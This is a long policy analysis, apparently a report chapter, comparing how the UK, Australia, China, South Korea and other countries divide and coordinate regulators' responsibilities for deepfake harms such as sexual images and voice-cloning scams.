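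Marisam concludes that Congress should mostly leave duplication to the bodies that already manage it. He argues that deliberate redundancy is rarely worthwhile, because an agency that repeats another's work has less time for its own and companies have two sets of rules to follow. He makes an exception for catastrophic or irreversible harms. For example, several agencies gather intelligence on terrorism, and two departments must approve removing some species from the endangered list. In such cases he wants Congress or the White House to order the redundancy openly, so that officials do not mistake it for waste. He adds that redundancy within one agency can take fewer resources, as with the three laboratories the Energy Department keeps to check nuclear weapons.

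His argument depends heavily on the White House. Its budget office reviews important regulations for duplication, and both that office and Justice Department lawyers can settle disputes. Freeman and Rossi note that the review does not cover independent agencies' regulations. Ofcom and the ICO are also independent of ministers, so a British government cannot settle the boundary between them by instruction in the same way.

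Stepping back can also create a gap if each agency expects the other to act, as may have happened with the boating equipment that GAO examined. American courts provide a partial safeguard. In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard's unused power over seamen's working conditions did not stop OSHA from regulating them. An agency in OSHA's position can therefore regulate where another agency has authority but has not used it.

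Marisam's exception for irreversible harm matters for sexual deepfakes because no one can reliably recall an image once copies have spread, even though one image is not a catastrophe on the scale of a terrorist attack. His test would therefore support adding a second enforcer for intimate images if that enforcer cost little and found cases the first missed.

### Coordination in shared regulatory space

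Freeman and Rossi think that "redundancy" is a misleading word for most of these arrangements, and they prefer "shared regulatory space". They distinguish four kinds:

- **Overlapping functions:** two agencies have essentially the same job. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law.
- **Related assignments:** agencies do similar work on different products or sectors. The FDA sets safety standards for most food, and the Agriculture Department does so for meat and poultry.
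- **Interacting assignments:** agencies with different missions depend on each other. Border guards patrol land that conservation agencies manage.
- **Required agreement:** nobody can proceed until several agencies approve, as with some power lines on federal land.

The British response to Grok is closest to related assignments, since Ofcom and the ICO apply different laws to the same companies. When a bank and a phone company each see half of a voice-cloning scam, their regulators have interacting assignments.

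Freeman and Rossi doubt that consolidating agencies would solve these four problems. Legislators and interest groups defend the agencies they know, and a merger may move a dispute inside one organisation. Freeman and Rossi instead recommend coordination tools matched to the problem. Joint rulemaking suits agencies that must impose the same binding standard on companies, because it is public and hard to undo. Consultation suits an agency with a closed culture that needs outside information. Memoranda of understanding, which are written agreements between agencies, are quick and flexible and suit internal matters such as sharing staff or dividing cases. The president can push agencies to use any of these tools. Where conflict is severe, Freeman and Rossi think someone must have the power to decide.

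Their approach assumes that agencies gain from working together, or that somebody above them can insist on it. It also needs people and money. Agencies may free-ride by signing an agreement and then doing little, and many agreements are hard for outsiders to find. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, raises the separate concern that laws requiring agencies to coordinate may blur executive accountability and insulate the agencies from the president. Parliamentary systems face a similar risk, because each regulator can point to the joint process when a minister or a committee asks who made the decision.

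### Evidence from other fields

Researchers have tested parts of these theories, though in fields far from deepfakes. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues used data on public-private partnerships in China, in which private contractors work on public projects under government rules. They found that redundancy among government bodies raised the contractors' costs of complying with those rules, though not by the same amount with each increase in redundancy. This supports Marisam on cost. The study measured only the burden on contractors, so it cannot show whether the extra bodies also caught more failures, as Landau would expect.

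The evidence on central review comes from officials' opinions. Lisa Schultz Bressman and Michael Vandenbergh surveyed EPA officials about the White House office that reviews their regulations. According to Marisam, most thought the office helped coordinate EPA's rules with those of other agencies, but 60% said it never or rarely prevented inconsistencies among EPA's own rules. EPA officials may not be typical of agency staff, and they had reasons to resent an office that could send back their work.

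Freeman and Rossi's main case study is a successful joint rule on greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy for cars, which EPA and the federal road safety agency wrote in 2010 after decades of little cooperation. The agencies formed joint technical teams and shared data. The road safety agency revised parts of its computer model after seeing EPA's research, but each agency kept its own model. Carmakers got a single national set of standards. The case shows that agencies can coordinate without losing their independent judgement, but it is one favourable example. Freeman had also worked in the White House on several of the policies the article covers.

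Other cases turned out worse, despite interagency agreements in one and a merger in the other. About fifteen federal agencies had a part in food safety, with 71 agreements between them, yet GAO found in 2008 that oversight was inconsistent and coordination ineffective. The Department of Homeland Security combined functions from more than forty agencies, but disputes over drug investigations continued. GAO concluded that the arrangement could duplicate investigations and put officers at risk.

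Before 2008, American financial regulation had both overlaps and gaps. Several agencies could supervise the same institution or product, while some nonbank firms escaped regulation. Companies could also play one regulator against another. In 2010 Congress abolished one of the overlapping agencies and created a council to watch for risks across the financial system. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, use this reorganisation to show the harm of confusing overlap with a lack of coordination, two problems that need different remedies. Merging agencies removes an overlap, but if the problem was that agencies did not share information, those that remain may still not share it.

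None of these studies measured the share of cases that escaped every agency, the figure needed for the redundancy calculation. They are better evidence about burden and working relationships than about coverage.

### Five criteria for comparing designs

Freeman and Rossi judge coordination tools by efficiency, effectiveness and accountability. For synthetic media, effectiveness needs to be split into coverage, speed and consistency, because agencies can cover every case but still act too late or give a platform conflicting orders. This makes five criteria.

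| Criterion | Question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does some body have both the duty and a usable power for each harm at each stage? | Cases that every agency turned away; known cases that led to action |
| Consistency | Can a company obey all its instructions, and do similar cases end in similar ways? | Conflicting orders; different outcomes for like cases |
| Speed | How long does it take to act after a report or first warning? | Typical time to removal, a blocked payment or a charge, and the slowest cases |
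| Cost | What do agencies, companies and victims spend? | Staff and compliance costs; number of bodies a victim must contact |
| Accountability | Who must explain a failure, and who can challenge a decision? | A named responsible body; published decisions; a route of appeal |

Improving one of these often worsens another. Letting either of two agencies act alone improves coverage but increases mistaken orders. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect. Coordination also takes time. White House review of a typical American regulation can take up to ninety days, according to Marisam, who notes that reviewers would probably find more conflicts with more time. Agencies can accept such a delay when writing a general rule, but not when deciding what to do about one woman's image, so they need to settle in advance which of them will act.

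Accountability is the hardest criterion to measure, and scholars disagree about what it requires. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* traces the debate to a dispute between Carl Friedrich and Herman Finer in the early 1940s. Finer held that democratic government depends on clear lines of command and control. This view supports a single lead agency, because Parliament and the public know whom to blame. Landau's argument supports overlap, since a second agency may expose a failure that the lead agency would rather not disclose. A fair test should cover both whether someone clearly answers for a decision and whether anyone else could find a mistake in it.

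How much each criterion matters depends on the harm. Speed and coverage matter most for sexual deepfakes, and speed matters most for fraud. Election deepfakes also need quick decisions, but consistency and accountability matter more there because a mistaken removal can silence a lawful critic just before a vote.

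## Giving one agency the lead

Supporters of the lead-agency model expect it to give victims one place to go, build an expert staff and reduce the time spent deciding who should act. The results depend partly on what the agency handles. Australia's eSafety Commissioner deals with individual images, the UK's Ofcom with companies' systems, and the Cyberspace Administration of China with almost everything that people publish online.

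### Australia: removing one image at a time

The eSafety Commissioner regulates only online safety. According to Connor and Trengove's *Regulating image-based abuse*, it was the first government agency with a dedicated scheme for getting non-consensual intimate images taken down. The scheme began in 2018.

Suppose the woman in the fake nude lives in Brisbane. She can report the image to eSafety without complaining to the platform first. According to eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024), if the image meets the legal definition, staff usually start by asking the platform to remove it under its own terms of service, because in their experience this is generally faster. If the request fails, eSafety can issue a removal notice. The deadline for removal is 24 hours (eSafety, *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse*), down from 48 hours before January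 2022.

The notice can go to the platform, the company that hosts the site or the person who posted the image. Under eSafety's *IBA Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025), the agency can also direct that person to delete the image from their devices. If someone disobeys, eSafety can issue a formal warning or ask a court for a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction. If a platform rejects the woman's report, she can therefore get an independent decision, which the British system does not offer.

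Under freedom of information law, eSafety (2026) released figures on how often it used these powers from the 2021–22 financial year to December 2025.

| Scheme | Valid complaints | Met the legal threshold | Formal removal notices | Informal notifications to platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate images | 29,443 | 25,239 (86%) | 22 | 10,237 |
| Cyberbullying of a child | 10,780 | 4,945 (46%) | 3 | 2,618 |
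| Abuse of an adult | 13,585 | 640 (5%) | 22 | 1,423 |

Formal notices about intimate images are very rare, and 12 of the 22 went to hosting companies. Platforms may cooperate because they know an order could follow. eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women* reports that staff got more than 85% of image-based abuse material removed in 2024–25, while issuing one formal notice. The announcement does not define the total behind that percentage. It probably covers only the material staff tried to remove, since they sent 775 informal notifications that year, against 4,636 complaints that met the threshold.

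#### The Rotondo case

Anthony Rotondo posted deepfake images of several prominent Australian women on the now-closed site MrDeepFakes.com. According to McGlynn (2025), in *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, Rotondo at first refused to comply with removal notices. eSafety took him to the Federal Court. When he breached the court's orders, Justice Derrington fined him for contempt, including A$10,000 on one charge. In September 2025 the court imposed a penalty of A$343,500 plus costs.

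Farid reports in *'Strong message': deepfake porn creator cops huge fine* that almost two years had passed since eSafety brought the case. The judge accepted McGlynn's expert evidence that civil penalties can deter others. A single judgment cannot test that claim, and Rotondo was unusually easy to sue because he posted openly enough for eSafety to identify him.

#### Action against nudify services

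eSafety also regulates the companies that make the tools. Industry bodies draft codes of practice for each type of online service and eSafety registers them, or writes its own standard if a draft is inadequate. Breaking a code or standard can cost a company up to A$49.5 million.

In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company whose nudify sites attracted about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. People had used the sites to make fake nudes of Australian school students. eSafety (2025) announced in November that the company had withdrawn from Australia. The sites later returned with new owners and age checks, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*. In May 2026 eSafety gave another provider 14 days to introduce age checks, and the provider instead closed three services to Australians. By October, eight of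 the most widely used services had left or tightened their rules, as The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reports.

eSafety acted quickly here. The May direction came two months after the relevant codes took effect, as eSafety (2026) pointed out. But those codes exist to keep children away from sexual material. A nudify service with working age checks can comply with them while an adult customer uses it to undress a colleague, so the colleague still has to wait for the image to appear and then report it.

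Parliament partly addressed this in November 2026 by passing the Digital Duty of Care Act. Online services will have to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens or face fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) adds that the law replaces the industry codes, expands eSafety's powers over fake nudes and lets users sue companies for damages.

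Under the September draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), eSafety could give an app store or search engine 24 hours to remove an app or links to it if the app's predominant purpose or use was to generate fake nudes. If the Act kept that test, it covers dedicated nudify apps but not a general chatbot that some customers misuse. The draft also delayed both the new duty and the end of the codes until a year after assent.

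#### What eSafety leaves to others

Police and prosecutors deal with crimes. In a submission on Australia's deepfake offences, eSafety (2024) described its scheme as a complement to criminal justice. Scams fall mainly to the competition and financial regulators, and election material to the electoral commission. Parliament of Australia lists coordinating federal agencies on online safety among eSafety's legal functions, but this function does not let it direct the police.

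Non-sexual deepfakes are the biggest gap within eSafety's own field. The agency told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it may be unable to seek removal of a face swap, a fake dance video or a harmful meme, even if the material causes deep distress. This is because the legal threshold for abuse of adults requires an apparent intention to cause serious harm. Only 5% of valid complaints about such abuse met it, as the table shows.

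Two senators' bills would change this. Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026* (2026) describes one that would lower the threshold, and Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025* summarises the other, which covers realistic deepfakes generally. Lowering the threshold would help people whom the scheme now turns away, but it would also give the same official power over more satire and political argument.

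### United Kingdom: supervising companies' systems

Ofcom's duties under the Online Safety Act concern companies' systems, and it cannot order a platform to remove a particular post. A fake nude of one woman is therefore evidence of how well the platform's checks work. Ofcom writes codes of practice, and a company can follow them or show that other measures are equally effective. Staff then monitor the company and can open an investigation, impose a fine or accept promises to improve.

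A lead agency needs time to introduce new measures. Ofcom consulted on extending hash matching to intimate images in June 2025 and fast-tracked its decision in February 2026, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026). Ofcom confirmed the change in May, and the measure took effect on 30 September, 15 months after the consultation began.

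Once a measure applies, it can reach many more images than a complaints scheme. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) describes the early results. Ofcom contacted 25 high-risk services, mostly in a programme focused on pornography and instant messaging. Several began connecting to StopNCII's database of image fingerprints, and Ofcom opened investigations into two pornography providers. Other services blocked visitors from the UK. Blocking means fewer people near the victim can see an image, but the image stays online elsewhere, and Ofcom cannot issue a notice to have it removed.

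Ofcom's fines are small compared with the 10% of global revenue that the law allows. Ofcom says the provider it fined a total of £730,000 in September did put age checks in place. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudify site, £50,000 for having no age checks. As in Australia, the regulator used a rule that protects children from pornography to act against a nudify service.

Ofcom can also get results by accepting commitments. In May 2026, after what Ofcom (2026) called intensive engagement, X promised to assess reports of illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. X must send performance data every quarter for a year, and Ofcom received the first data in October. Because the 24-hour target is an average, some reports can wait much longer, and up to 15% have no time limit. The promise also does not cover intimate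 images, for which the law now sets a stricter limit of 48 hours for each report.

Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs in October that about 450 people there work on online safety (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing codes, which outsiders could mistake for inactivity, and was now moving on to enforcement. He also said that Meta had sued Ofcom three times and that 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X were opposing it in court that week.

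The police, the ICO and the financial regulators handle matters outside Ofcom's remit, and charities help individual victims. One of these charities, SWGfL, runs the Revenge Porn Helpline and StopNCII and has a partnership with Ofcom to share evidence about what works.

### China: one agency for online content

The Cyberspace Administration of China has the broadest mandate of the three. It is both a government regulator and the office of the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace. It licenses and supervises online services, controls online news and runs campaigns against content the authorities consider harmful.

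The Cyberspace Administration of China issued its main rules on deepfakes with the industry and public security ministries, and they took effect in January 2023. They cover "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Service providers must verify users' identities, check what users enter and what the system produces, and keep records. A provider that lets users edit faces or voices must prompt them to tell the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. The rules also forbid using these services to make or spread fake news.

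Labelling rules followed in September 2025, with the broadcasting regulator as a fourth issuing body. They require an explicit label that people can see or hear, and an implicit label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. Platforms then check each upload and mark it in one of three ways:

- **Synthetic:** the metadata shows that AI generated the file.
- **Possibly synthetic:** the metadata does not show this, but the user declares it.
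- **Suspected synthetic:** there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform detects a label or other traces of generation.

A provider may supply a file without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

Labels can help someone who might believe a fake video, but they do little for a woman in a labelled sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if viewers know it is fake. A scammer can use a foreign or modified tool that adds no label, which leaves the platform to detect the fake by itself.

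The administration also runs short enforcement campaigns. In April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included "one-click undressing" apps and unauthorised face and voice cloning. In June it reported that platforms had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and acted against more than 3,700 accounts. These totals are far higher than eSafety's or Ofcom's, but they cover many kinds of content and do not show how many items were deepfakes, how many people got an image removed or how many removals were mistakes.

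Police investigate fraud and other crimes, and individuals can sue under the Civil Code, which forbids forging a person's likeness with information technology. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor after companies turned recordings of her voice into an AI product without her permission.

So far, few studies have compared this system with others. *Deepfake Governance in the US and China* (Li, Marabelli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts China's centralised, proactive approach with a fragmented, reactive one in the United States. It uses secondary sources to trace how each country made its policies, so it supports the claim that a central agency can write rules early, but does not test whether victims in China get help faster.

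### One door for victims

Of the three agencies, eSafety comes closest to giving victims of sexual deepfakes one place to go. It takes the complaint, decides whether the law covers the image and can order its removal. But it tells people to report criminal allegations to the local police and then to eSafety, so a victim who also wants the offender punished has to make two reports. Victims of non-sexual deepfakes may not be able to get them removed through either eSafety or the police.

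Chinese users can complain to the platform or to the administration's national reporting centre, but that centre takes reports about every kind of illegal content and is not a dedicated service for people depicted in images. A victim in the UK gets more personal help from a charity with no legal powers than from Ofcom.

Having one agency receive complaints also helps it regulate companies. eSafety heard from schools that students were using nudify apps on each other, and then acted against the apps' providers. Ofcom learns of such problems less directly. Cheshire said of the sexual images users made with Grok, "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know" what the tool had done. A regulator that regulates only companies' systems could narrow this gap by getting regular case data from the police and helplines, as Ofcom's partnership with SWGfL may allow.

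### Overload and neglected duties

eSafety's complaint numbers are rising fast. Its three schemes in the table and a fourth, for illegal or restricted content, received about 33,100 complaints in 2024–25. They received about 23,000 in the next six months alone. Most of the growth was in illegal or restricted content, which people may report without being the victim.

The intimate-image scheme also deals with sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share intimate images, real or fake, unless the victim pays. eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* (2026) says the agency received more than 3,300 reports of this crime in 2025, 86% of them from men and boys. In the second half of the year, eSafety counted more than 2,000 such complaints, and the scheme received 3,930 complaints in total. If all the extortion complaints came through the scheme, they were more than half of those it received.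 A removal notice can't help until the offender posts an image, so these victims mostly need the police, a bank and advice.

The change may explain part of an otherwise worrying trend. Between 2022–23 and 2024–25, intimate-image complaints that met the threshold fell by 45%, but informal notifications to platforms fell by 83%. Staff may have had fewer posted images to pursue or less time to pursue them, and the published totals don't show which. eSafety could settle the question by publishing how many complaints involved an image that was already online and how long each image took to come down.

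New duties could make the pressure worse. eSafety enforces Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and in August a Senate committee backed wider powers and higher penalties to enforce it, according to MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026). The Digital Duty of Care Act will add supervising companies' systems to eSafety's duties. Ofcom has 450 staff doing that work. Cheshire thinks Ofcom is about the right size but says it still needs more resources for online safety, particularly for Britain's planned social media ban.

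Both agencies therefore face a version of Biber's problem of secondary goals. Child protection is the most popular part of their work and has the clearest rules, such as age checks. An agency can neglect adult victims even when deepfakes are among its top priorities. A separate budget for intimate-image complaints, with published removal times, would make it harder for the agency to move staff to other duties unnoticed.

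### Political pressure and power over speech

Concentrating powers in one agency also gives politicians more reason to try to influence it. A minister appoints the eSafety Commissioner, and the British government appoints Ofcom's chair. When Cheshire promised MPs details of a review of Ofcom's online safety structure and resources, he said he probably needed "a first round with the Secretary of State" before he could share them. Regulators normally discuss money with ministers, so this isn't evidence of capture, but it shows that an agency that wants to grow has to go to ministers.

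An agency that gets most of its powers from one statute can also lose them if that statute is repealed. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the Digital Duty of Care Act if his party wins the 2028 election. His Liberal Party had complained in *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form* that the draft left too much power with the communications minister. The US ambassador added that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. This objection is much weaker for fake nudes, which the law can define narrowly, than for a general duty to prevent harm.

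In Australia, eSafety has made at least one clear mistake about lawful speech. It ordered X to remove a post in which a Canadian activist, Chris Elston, attacked a transgender man in Australia. In July 2025, more than a year later, the Administrative Review Tribunal overturned the order because the post did not meet the legal test for abuse of an adult.

That safeguard works best for formal orders. eSafety sent more than 10,000 informal notifications about intimate images and issued only 22 removal notices. A platform that removes a post after an informal request has made its own decision, so the person who posted it may have no official order to challenge. Faster removal probably justifies this for fake nudes, since few people have a legitimate interest in keeping one online. It does not justify it for political deepfakes, and an agency that wants one removed should have to issue a formal,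 published decision.

Ofcom has no power over single posts, so no official decides that a particular post must go. This protects speech better in that respect, but a platform facing a large fine may still set its filters to delete lawful material. In China the Cyberspace Administration both protects people from impersonation and enforces political censorship. Its ban on fake news gives the same officials power over a scam video and an inconvenient account of a public event, and China has no independent regulator or free press to expose abuse of that power.

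### A single digital regulator

Some reformers would go further and create one regulator for digital companies. In the United States, Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed a Digital Platform Commission in 2023, with five commissioners who could write rules for platforms. The same year Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed another commission, which would license the largest platforms and could revoke a licence after repeated serious lawbreaking. Congress passed neither bill.

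One argument for a single commission is that few engineers who understand AI systems want to work for a regulator, and several agencies compete for them. A commission could also set rules before harm occurs, whereas consumer and competition agencies mostly act afterwards. With a broad mandate over digital services, it could avoid gaps like the one that leaves some chatbots outside the Online Safety Act.

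Ofcom is a partial test of the idea. It already regulates telecoms, broadcasting, post, radio spectrum and online safety, so it can follow some deepfakes across phone networks and social media. Cheshire argued that a regulator has to understand the whole digital economy to be effective. Yet the gaps over chatbots and scam adverts arose inside Ofcom's field, because Parliament had defined the services too narrowly or the rules were not ready. Changing the definition of the services covered could close the chatbot gap in online safety law, which merging Ofcom with the ICO would not have narrowed.

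Deepfake harms also extend beyond digital companies. When a cloned voice persuades a mother to transfer money, the bank can stop the payment, and its regulator needs to know about banking as well as AI. A single digital regulator would have to take over part of the bank regulator's work or share the case with it. The two American bills would have kept the Federal Trade Commission, so a new commission would have overlapped with it. Merging regulators can also remove the chance that one notices another's mistake.

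Even China's lead agency relies on other bodies. The Cyberspace Administration issued its labelling rules with three of them because it needed the industry ministry's powers over telecoms, the police's over crime and the broadcasting regulator's over television. In the UK, a House of Lords committee responded to the fragmentation of digital regulation in 2019 by recommending a new Digital Authority to coordinate the existing regulators without replacing them.

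## Coordinating regulators through a council

The UK has the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which regulators started in July 2020, instead of the Digital Authority that the Lords committee proposed. Australian regulators formed a similar group in March 2022. Neither can give its members orders. South Korea chose stronger coordination after a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024, putting the prime minister's office, and later a ministry, in charge of the joint work.

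### What a council can and cannot do

In a council, staff from Ofcom and the FCA can link the phone companies' and banks' separate figures on voice-cloning scams. The regulators can share engineers, pay for one study of voice cloning instead of two, and issue a joint statement on what companies should do. They can also show each other draft guidance, so that the FCA does not tell a bank to keep recordings that the ICO would tell it to delete. If a complaint reaches the wrong regulator, people who already know each other can pass it on quickly.

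Member regulators keep their existing powers, and the council cannot fine a phone company, order content removed or outvote a member. In UK administrative law, a regulator must itself make the decisions Parliament assigned to it, and a court can overturn a decision made on another body's instructions. Confidentiality laws also limit what members can tell each other. A regulator often cannot pass on a company's information without a legal provision that allows it, known as an information-sharing gateway.

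A legislature can give a council more power than this. The EU's data protection board, for example, can settle some disputes between national authorities with a binding decision. Without such a law, a council is most useful when its members conflict because they did not know each other's plans, and much less useful when they want different outcomes.

A council cannot fill a gap in its members' powers. Even if all four members of the DRCF had agreed in February 2026 that standalone chatbots should not generate images undressing women, Ofcom could not have investigated one that did.

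### The British and Australian forums

The DRCF's members are Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority. The FCA, which describes the DRCF as a voluntary forum, joined as a full member in April 2021 after a period as an observer. A voluntary forum cannot charge companies fees, so it depends on the money and staff its members contribute. Each member can therefore free-ride on the others' contributions, as in Ting's model. Members also need the same staff for their statutory duties.

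The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* promised joint work on the most complex questions in competition, consumer protection, communications and data rights. According to DRCF, the forum has since worked on helping its members recruit and train digital specialists, studied emerging technologies, and started an international network of similar groups. Its latest workplan, published in April (DRCF, 2026), adds research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the measures regulators use to manage them. MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) reports that the members also pledged to work together on online harms.

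The forum's main work on deepfakes is *The Future of Synthetic Media* (DRCF, 2024), which looks three to five years ahead. It covers benefits as well as harmful content and disinformation, and discusses watermarks and labels. The DRCF presented it as a summary of stakeholders' views and not as its members' policy, so companies could not learn from it what Ofcom or the ICO would require. When people used Grok to make sexual images just over a year later, the two regulators opened separate investigations.

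Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG) has four members: the competition and consumer regulator, the media and communications regulator, the information commissioner, who enforces privacy law, and eSafety. eSafety is both a member of this council and the lead agency for intimate images. In June 2026 the members signed a memorandum of understanding to formalise their cooperation. According to AdNews' *Regulators join forces on digital platform oversight* (2026), they agreed to share information only where the law permits it, so the memorandum creates no new gateways for sharing.

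In a 2024 working paper, DP-REG examined what multimodal foundation models mean for consumer protection, competition, the media, privacy and online safety. These models can handle several kinds of material, such as text, images and sound. Studying one technology across every member's field does part of the mapping that a government needs before it reassigns responsibility, but someone still has to change a law or open a case to close a gap.

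A forum's membership limits which deepfake harms it can follow. Neither forum includes an election authority or the police, who investigate the makers of sexual deepfakes. DP-REG also lacks a financial regulator, so the competition regulator has to go outside the forum to discuss scam payments.

Much of the evidence on what the forums achieve comes from the forums themselves. In the 2024–25 report, DP-REG's chair credits the forum with better outcomes for platform regulation, but the report then lists useful activities, such as the multimodal paper, rather than outcomes. An independent evaluator would have to ask companies whether they had received fewer conflicting instructions, and check whether complaints involving more than one regulator were answered faster.

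### Ireland, the Netherlands and Canada

Other countries have copied the idea with different members. Ireland's Digital Regulators Group consists of the media, telecoms, data protection, and competition and consumer regulators. The Dutch Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform began in 2021 with the authorities for consumers and markets, financial markets, data protection and the media. Like the DRCF, it includes a financial regulator, which can help trace a scam from the advert to the payment. The Irish group's telecoms regulator is more useful against scam calls. Both groups align regulators within one country, unlike the EU's boards, which bring together national regulators from different member states.

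The Canadian Digital Regulators Forum published a paper on synthetic media in September 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert (2025), the paper emphasised effects on Canadian content production, competition, privacy and copyright. These topics are close to the fields of the forum's members, the broadcasting, competition, privacy and copyright bodies. In such a discussion, sexual deepfakes come up mainly as a privacy problem, and the theft of people's savings hardly comes up at all.

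### South Korea's government-led response

In 2024, sexual deepfakes of students spread through South Korean schools and universities. By late August, 781 people, more than a third of them minors, had asked a state-backed support centre for help with deepfakes that year (The Korea Times' *Minors most vulnerable to deepfake sex crimes*, 2024). Police began a crackdown on 28 August. Two days later, the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which coordinates ministries for the prime minister, held the first inter-ministerial meeting on legislation (Asia Business Daily's *Possession, Purchase, and Viewing of 'Deepfake' All Punishable*).

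A task force under the office's first deputy head announced a fuller package of measures on 6 November. Possessing or watching a sexual deepfake was already a crime by then. The task force wanted to let police work undercover when the victim was an adult, since the law allowed this only when the victim was a minor. It planned to fine platforms more aggressively and confiscate the profits of deepfake businesses. The number of people monitoring social media would rise from 12 to 26, according to ABC News. Police had detained 506 suspects that year, 411 of them teenagers, The Independent reported.

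Unlike a voluntary forum, the task force could promise most of this because it belonged to a government that could propose laws and budgets. Several bodies are still responsible for enforcing those laws.

| Body | Its part of the work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| National Police Agency | Investigates people who make, share, buy or watch sexual deepfakes, and people who run illegal sites | Foreign services often do not answer requests for data |
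| Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission | Supervises what platforms do about illegal sexual material | Held no full meeting in its first six months |
| Content review committee | Decides whether online material is illegal and seeks its removal or blocking | Its predecessor lost its quorum for nine months |
| Central support centre for victims | Finds copies and asks sites to delete them | Sites repost the material or ignore the request |

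Platforms do much of the removal. In 2025 Naver, Google, Kakao and other companies deleted or blocked about 140,000 illegal sexual items, including deepfakes (장, 2026, *'성 착취물' 등 불법영상 14만여 건 삭제·차단*). The figure comes from companies the media regulator supervises, so it excludes illegal sites that ignore Korean law.

#### Nine months without a quorum

The review committee's predecessor stopped making decisions after its chair resigned in June 2025 and left it without enough members. In September the National Assembly voted 176 to 1 to abolish the media regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, and create a successor with a wider remit (Asia Business Daily's *National Assembly Passes Bill to Abolish Korea Communications Commission*). The new regulator held its first full meeting on 10 April 2026 (Digital Today, 2026).

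The review committee, which also has a new name and members, met on 12 March 2026 and inherited about 207,000 pending items. Digital Today reports that about 9,000 concerned broadcasting and the rest included deepfake, gambling, drug and copyright cases. In October 2025 the acting head of staff had admitted to parliament that the body was not dealing immediately with deepfake sex crime videos. A February 2026 law let members decide more matters in writing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Act on the Establishment and Operation* (2026).

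Coordination did not protect victims from this failure, because no other body in the government's response could make the review committee's decisions. Overlapping responsibilities gave victims some protection, since the police could still arrest offenders and the support centre could still ask sites to delete images.

#### A joint team

By spring 2026 the government had helped about 53,000 victims of digital sex crimes with some 1.53 million deletions. Kim (2026) explains in *Even after deletion, it went back up* why this was not enough. Staff reported one web address at a time, and the same site could post the video again. The law provided penalties for refusing a deletion request, but an official said they had almost never been imposed.

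In May the government set up an eight-person joint team from the gender equality ministry, the media regulator and the police. A prime ministerial decree gave it a formal basis, which neither the DRCF nor DP-REG has. The support centre gives the team data on illegal sites, and the team can refer the sites to investigators, pursue fines and seek to have them blocked quickly. The Korea Times' *Korea launches joint task force to crack down on digital sex crimes* also reports that even clear cases had needed a slow review before anyone could block a site.

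Three months later, a government-wide council of the same bodies published a plan after studying 34,628 sites that the support centre had recorded since 2018. *정부, '불법사이트 특별수사팀' 신설...배너 수익원도 원천 차단* (서, 2026) reports that 6,683 of these sites were still accessible, though some only through a virtual private network, and that technical traces pointed to 385 groups of sites that seemed to share an operator. The study also used police files on 126 sites, whose operators had earned about 30.4 billion won, largely from banner adverts for businesses such as gambling and prostitution.

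These findings support measures that no single body would have chosen based only on its own files. The ministry, the police and the media regulator plan to jointly ask foreign hosting companies to stop serving a site, and to pass Korean victims' complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission. The government also wants to set up a police team for illegal sites, make running one a separate crime, and ban advertising on them. The gender equality minister would get an emergency power to ask telecoms companies to block sites that keep refusing deletion requests.

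For the longer term, the government is considering a special law to create a single system covering victims' reports, removal orders and penalties for companies. This would move South Korea closer to Australia's lead-agency model. *디지털 성범죄 대응, 차단 넘어 피해자 회복에 초점 맞춰야* (박, 2026) reports criticism that the joint measures prioritize stronger blocking and still do too little to help victims recover.

### Did coordination reduce the harm?

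Police recorded 1,176 sexual deepfake offences from January to October 2026, 26% fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025. They credit the decline to heavier penalties and the government-wide response (김, 2026, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*). But the number of deepfake sex videos sent for content review has risen again (The Korea Herald, 2026, *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure*).

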